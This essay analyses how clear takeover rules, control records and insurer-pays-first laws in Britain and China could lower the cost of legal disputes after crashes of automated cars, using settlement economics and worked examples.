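Reading a car's log after a crash requires paid experts. Clear rules, set in advance, on how much warning the user is owed, what the car should do and who is responsible for each failure ought to leave lawyers and experts less to argue about. This reasoning holds better for some costs than for others, and hardly anyone has measured the effect.

### Where the money goes

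The total cost of disputes is the number of disputes multiplied by the average cost of resolving one. This includes experts' fees and months of waiting, which leave the two sides worse off overall, but excludes compensation, which passes from one party to the other.

| Part of the cost | Example at the lane closure | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | The injured road worker sues the user, the owner and the manufacturer because it is unclear who answers | Responsibility map |
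| Investigation | Working out when the takeover request came | Control record |
| Experts | Arguing about how much warning was enough, and whether the car should have stopped in its lane | Takeover rules for the warning, fallback rules for the stop |
| Lawyers | Arguing about whose job it was to act | Responsibility map and takeover rules |
| Delay | The worker waits for money while the others argue | A rule that one party pays first |
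| Claims between insurers and manufacturers | The insurer tries to recover what it paid | Control record and responsibility map |

The measures depend on one another. A log may record that the user had 6.2 seconds to respond, but if the law requires only "sufficient time", both sides still need an expert to assess whether 6.2 seconds was sufficient. A ten-second rule is also of little use if nobody can establish when the ten seconds began.

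### When the parties settle

Most claims end in a settlement, because a trial costs both sides money. In the standard economic model, which William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed in the early 1970s, the parties go to trial only when they disagree by more than a settlement would save them:

(*p*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>d</sub>) × *A* > *C*

Here *A* is the award if the claimant wins, *p*<sub>c</sub> is the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning, *p*<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, and *C* is what the two sides together save by settling.

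Suppose the road worker's claim is worth £200,000 and each side would save £30,000 by settling, or £60,000 between them.

| | Unclear record | Clear record |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's estimate of the chance of winning | 70% | 55% |
| Manufacturer's estimate of the worker's chance | 30% | 45% |
| Gap between expected awards | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| Least the worker will accept | £110,000 | £80,000 |
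| Most the manufacturer will pay | £90,000 | £120,000 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement between £80,000 and £120,000 |

With these figures, the parties settle whenever their estimates are less than 30 percentage points apart. For a worker with a £2 million claim and joint savings of £200,000, the limit is 10 points. A record clear enough to settle a claim for a broken leg may therefore not settle one for paralysis. The limit also falls if the loser has to pay both sides' costs, because each side then expects the other to pay. In the smaller case, it falls from 30 points to 23.

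Cheaper trials give the parties less reason to settle. If a good control record halves the cost of a trial, they save only £30,000 by settling, and they will go to court when their estimates of the claimant's chance of winning differ by more than 15 percentage points. Two parties whose estimates are 60% and 40% would have settled before but now go to court. Total costs can still fall, but only if the record brings the parties' estimates closer together as well as making the evidence cheaper to present.

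The model also assumes that the two sides differ only in their judgement. When the manufacturer has the log and the worker does not, the worker cannot tell a fair offer from a low one. Both sides need to see the log before they negotiate. In China, the Supreme People's Court's September opinion helps. Courts may now require manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over true and complete event records, according to National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史* (2026).

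### Ten seconds or "sufficient time"?

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules with standards in "Rules versus Standards" (1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires, such as a wait of ten seconds, before people act. With a standard, such as "sufficient time", they leave a court to decide afterwards. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to do the research and choose the number, but standards cost more to apply, because the parties have to repeat that work in each case. Detailed rules are therefore cheaper overall when similar cases come up often.

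If a fixed takeover time costs £2 million more to research and negotiate than a general phrase, and saves £5,000 in expert and legal fees per dispute, it would pay for itself after 400 disputes. With BMW and Mercedes out of the Level 3 market, Europe could take many years to reach that number.

But Kaplow also counted the costs to people who consult the law before they act. Every manufacturer that designs a Level 3 car has to decide how long the car should wait for the driver to respond, and a rule that sets a fixed time saves each of them from guessing. This makes a rule worthwhile even if few cars crash. A standard is still cheaper for rare events, such as a takeover request in a smoke-filled tunnel, because they happen too seldom to justify the work of drafting a rule.

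Kaplow treated complexity as a separate question, because a rule can be simple or detailed. A takeover time that varied with traffic and the user's condition, like the adaptive time budget from Delft, would suit people better than a flat ten seconds. But it would cost more to apply after a crash, since an investigator would have to reconstruct how dense the traffic was and what the system had predicted about the user.

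### Britain's insurer-pays-first law

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with delay by separating payment from blame. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, section 2 makes its insurer liable for the damage. The road worker does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless, only that the car at least partly caused the accident. The user can also claim for their own injuries, which third-party insurance does not normally allow a driver to do. Section 2 does not require the insurer to pay for damage to the car itself.

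Section 3 reduces the payment if the victim was partly at fault. If the worker had stepped outside the coned-off area and a court put their share of the blame at 20%, a £200,000 claim would become £160,000. The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when that was inappropriate.

Section 4 lets a policy exclude an insured person's own injuries in two situations. One is an accident caused directly by software changes that the policy prohibits and that the person made or knew about. The other is a failure to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. In both situations, the insurer still pays the worker and can then reclaim the money from the insured person responsible. Insurers may not add further exclusions.

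Once the insurer and the worker have fixed the amount, section 5 makes anyone else who was liable to the worker equally liable to the insurer. The insurer then has two years to sue. Its claim against the manufacturer is no stronger than the worker's would have been, so the insurer still has to prove a defect or negligence. The two companies therefore still have the hardest argument, but they have lawyers and engineers, and the worker already has the money.

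There is also less reason to dispute who was driving. If the user had carelessly taken over a second before impact, the worker would have an ordinary negligence claim, which the same insurer would normally pay too. The question matters most to the manufacturer and to the user, who can claim for their own injuries only if the car was driving itself.

We don't yet know how much money the Act saves, because there can be no record of claims under it until the government authorises a vehicle. Insurers will need the manufacturer's data to recover anything. *From Driver to Data* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, calls access to data critical for insurers under the British rules.

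### The Beijing paper on insurance disputes

A Chinese court has tried to settle such arguments before they arise. On 21 October 2026, the Beijing Financial Court, the Beijing office of the national financial regulator and the Insurance Association of China published an analysis of likely insurance disputes over connected cars. According to Securities Times' *智驾出险谁担责* (2026), it covers who is liable, whom the insurer pays, how to prove facts with vehicle data, and how an insurer recovers its payment. Judges from the court then used hypothetical cases to explain its reasoning.

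China National Radio's *智能驾驶发生交通事故谁来赔* (2026) describes a case in which a man called Liu lends his Level 3 car to Zhou. The car hits a pedestrian while driving itself, a few days after the manufacturer remotely changed the car's software. The manufacturer produces a log showing that Zhou ignored a takeover request. Zhou replies that the warning was too short.

The judges ask who was performing the driving task and what state the controls were in. If the system was on and had not issued a takeover request, the manufacturer is liable for a defective product. If it had issued one and the user had not taken over after a "reasonable buffer period", responsibility returns to the user. In Zhou's case, they would divide the cost between Zhou and the manufacturer according to fault, while Liu, who did nothing wrong by lending the car, would owe nothing. The Supreme People's Court had set out this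 kind of split for driver assistance, and the judges extend it to Level 3.

The pedestrian does not have to wait for that division. Compulsory insurance pays first and commercial insurance second, and the insurer may not refuse to pay because the manufacturer is responsible for the traffic offence. After paying, the insurer can claim against the manufacturer.

This sets a clear order of payment but relies on a vague test. Zhou's whole defence was that there was too little time, and "reasonable" doesn't settle how much time is enough. If the log showed eight seconds, one expert could call the buffer reasonable and another too short, which is how two sides end up with estimates of 70% and 30%.

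Another invented case concerns an insurance policy that doubles its limit from 2 million to 4 million yuan if the driver-assistance system was on. The insurer cannot tell from the data whether it was, and the car's owner refuses to release the dashcam video. CCTV News' *智能汽车事故理赔举证责任如何分配* (2026) sets out how the judges would deal with this:

1. The person claiming proves the accident, the loss and the insurance contract, and offers some initial evidence that the system was on.
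2. If the manufacturer alone holds the decisive data, the claimant can ask the court to order it to produce them.
3. If the manufacturer refuses without good reason, or has failed to keep the data as the law requires, the court can find against it on that point. The insurer can use the finding when it seeks recovery.
4. If the main obstacle is the owner's unjustified refusal to release the video, the claim to the higher limit fails.
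5. Either way, the insurer still pays a valid claim up to the ordinary limit of 2 million yuan.

The last step probably saves the most, because it confines the argument to the part of the claim that depends on the missing fact. The judges would also protect privacy by limiting road video to the relevant minutes and obscuring faces. Sound and pictures from inside the car would need separate consent, and an owner could withhold them without breaking the contract.

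Recovering payouts is the weakest part of the process. Zhang Lang, chief actuary of the insurer PICC Property and Casualty, said at the launch that insurers may struggle to obtain crash data and prove a technical defect, according to China Youth Daily's *法律规则如何跟上智能驾驶发展* (2026). Wang Wei of the carmaker BAIC also wanted clearer standards but feared that too much liability would shift to manufacturers. The paper recommends stating in policies when higher limits apply, adding specific permission to retrieve crash data, and building shared systems to handle that data.

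In November, the Insurance Association approved model policy terms for pilot regions. Insurers must still file prices and adapt their systems before selling the policies. The economist Liu Chunsheng told Beijing Business Today that carmakers and insurers had until now mostly made separate deals with differing terms, which led to many disputes over claims (*智能网联新能源车险示范条款“过审”*, 2026). In the same article, the insurance executive Long Ge said that insurers who paid and could not recover the money spread the cost over all car owners.

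### What happened to no-fault insurance

In the 1970s, a number of US states tried to make car-crash disputes cheaper by adopting no-fault insurance. Under this system, injured people claim their medical bills and lost wages from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash. In return, they give up some of their right to sue. According to RAND's *The U.S. experience with no-fault automobile insurance* (2010), supporters promised a quicker, fairer and less contentious system, which they hoped would also be less expensive.

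The savings did not last. Injury costs under no-fault were 12% higher than under ordinary fault-based insurance in 1987 and 73% higher by 2004, according to Insurance Journal's report on the study. Medical costs were the main reason. *No-Fault Insurance at 40*, from the American insurers' association NAMIC, contrasts no-fault with health insurance, which can hold down medical costs through managed care.

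RAND also found that no-fault and fault-based states had come to have similar patterns of litigation and similar payments for pain and suffering, although fewer lawsuits were supposed to be no-fault's chief advantage. RAND could not explain exactly why medical costs rose so much. The law firm Colodny Fass points out that the study also did not evaluate how far no-fault moved costs between car insurers, health insurers and medical providers. Some of the increase may therefore be a transfer from health insurance.

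The same thing need not happen under Britain's scheme, because it keeps the usual rules on damages and the right to sue, and lets the insurer pursue whoever was responsible. But making claims easier could still lead to more or larger claims. Suppose dispute costs are 30% of what insurers spend on crashes, compensation is the rest, and clear rules cut dispute costs in half. That saves 15% of the total, but a 21% rise in compensation would cancel the saving. Some of that rise might be a good thing, if it went to injured people who would otherwise have given up.

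### What anyone has measured for automated vehicles

The published evidence on claim times for automated vehicles is little more than individual cases. Liu, a Beijing driver, told a reporter that he was using driver assistance when his car was scraped after a missed takeover request. His claim took more than two months because the insurer had to investigate who was responsible (Huanqiu, *智驾开始普及,车险“水土不服”问题咋解决*). An insurer that paid first could have settled his claim in days and argued with the manufacturer later.

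The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla came more than six years after the crash, whereas the driver settled before the trial. This fits the idea that claims about a car's design take longer to resolve than claims about careless driving, but the case is a poor guide to ordinary ones because of the size of the award and the dispute over missing evidence.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of takeover rules on the cost of disputes. Researchers could use the Chinese pilots to measure something close to it. They could compare how long disputes take, the legal fees and the share of claims contested before and after the model terms are introduced, and do the same for similar cars in regions outside the pilots. They would need to start collecting baseline figures now.

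A study of whether clear rules make disputes cheaper has to separate the cost of each dispute from the number of crashes. Suppose a fleet with human drivers has 1,000 injury claims a year, each costing £20,000 to resolve, for a total of £20 million. If automation prevents 80% of them, roughly in line with Waymo's own figures, the total falls to £4 million with no change in the rules. Even if each remaining claim cost twice as much, the total would still fall to £8 million. The right measure of the rules is therefore the cost per claim for injuries of similar severity. A falling total may only show that a manufacturer's cars crash less, which is a larger benefit than cheaper disputes.

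### How clear rules can backfire

A precise limit can lead to disputes over cases close to it. According to a salesperson interviewed by the China Securities Journal for *智驾险仍徘徊“兜底服务”阶段* (2025), the Chinese carmaker XPeng sells a guarantee for 239 yuan a year that covers crashes caused by its driver assistance until five seconds after the system switches off. This removes any incentive to switch the system off just before impact. But the parties can dispute whether a crash came 4.9 or 5.1 seconds after the system switched off, as well as whether the system caused it.

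Most crashes will fall well inside or well outside any limit, so a precise rule should still prevent more disputes than it creates. Lawmakers can also increase the user's share of the loss gradually. If a user who takes more than ten seconds to respond must bear half of a £200,000 loss, and one who responds sooner bears none, a fraction of a second can change what the user owes by £100,000. If the share instead rises by ten percentage points a second, from nothing at ten seconds to half at fifteen, a one-second timing error changes the amount by £20,000, which is too little to fight over when settling saves £60,000.

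Moving liability from drivers to manufacturers makes fault more expensive to prove. One witness or a phone record may be enough to show that a driver was looking at a phone, but showing that software was defective may take engineers months. If that work costs £150,000, an insurer that has paid £30,000 for a broken wrist will not pursue the manufacturer. The dispute looks cheap because nobody brings it, but the insurer's customers pay for the injury through their premiums, and the manufacturer has less reason to fix the software.

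Insurers can partly solve this by combining claims. If the same fault has led to 40 payments of £30,000, the engineering work costs £3,750 a claim and could recover £1.2 million. The EU's new presumptions of defect reduce the cost further. An insurer and a manufacturer could also agree in advance to split every claim where the control record shows the ADS was on. British motor insurers used to have similar "knock-for-knock" agreements, under which each paid for its own customer's car regardless of who was to blame.

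Manufacturers may also write the rules in their own favour, especially if they sell the car, hold the data and decide whether their guarantee applies. In July 2026 the same newspaper, 中国证券报 (2026), reported a proposal by Kang Leishan for an independent referee. The manufacturer would supply the data, a third party would write the report, a regulator would supervise, and the insurer would pay based on the report. This adds a fee to every case, so it makes most sense for cases with serious injuries or contested logs.

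Courts and legislators can address the wording of insurance policies and owners' manuals. The British Act permits only a few exclusions, so an insurer cannot refuse to pay because a user took 11 seconds to respond. Song Yi, vice-president of the Beijing Financial Court, said in July that the court would restrain insurers that use vague terms or technical barriers to avoid paying, according to Cover News in *北京金融法院* (2026). These limits apply more readily to policies than to manuals, so a court should also be free to disregard a manual that demands a faster response than people can give.

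Cheap settlements can also hide a defect. If 40 people injured by the same fault settle privately with a dozen insurers, each insurer sees three or four cases and may miss the pattern. A public trial is slow and expensive, but other victims and regulators learn from it. A month after the Tesla verdict, Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) predicted more lawsuits. More lawsuits raise the cost of disputes, but some may expose faults that would otherwise injure more people.

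Parties can still settle quickly as long as the information about the claim is kept. The Beijing judges recommend promptly reporting signs of a product defect to regulators and publishing typical cases. A stricter rule would let the parties keep the settlement amount confidential but require the insurer to send the regulator the software version, the takeover timings and the cause of the claim. With all 40 reports together, an analyst could see that the same software version had missed the same kind of closure.
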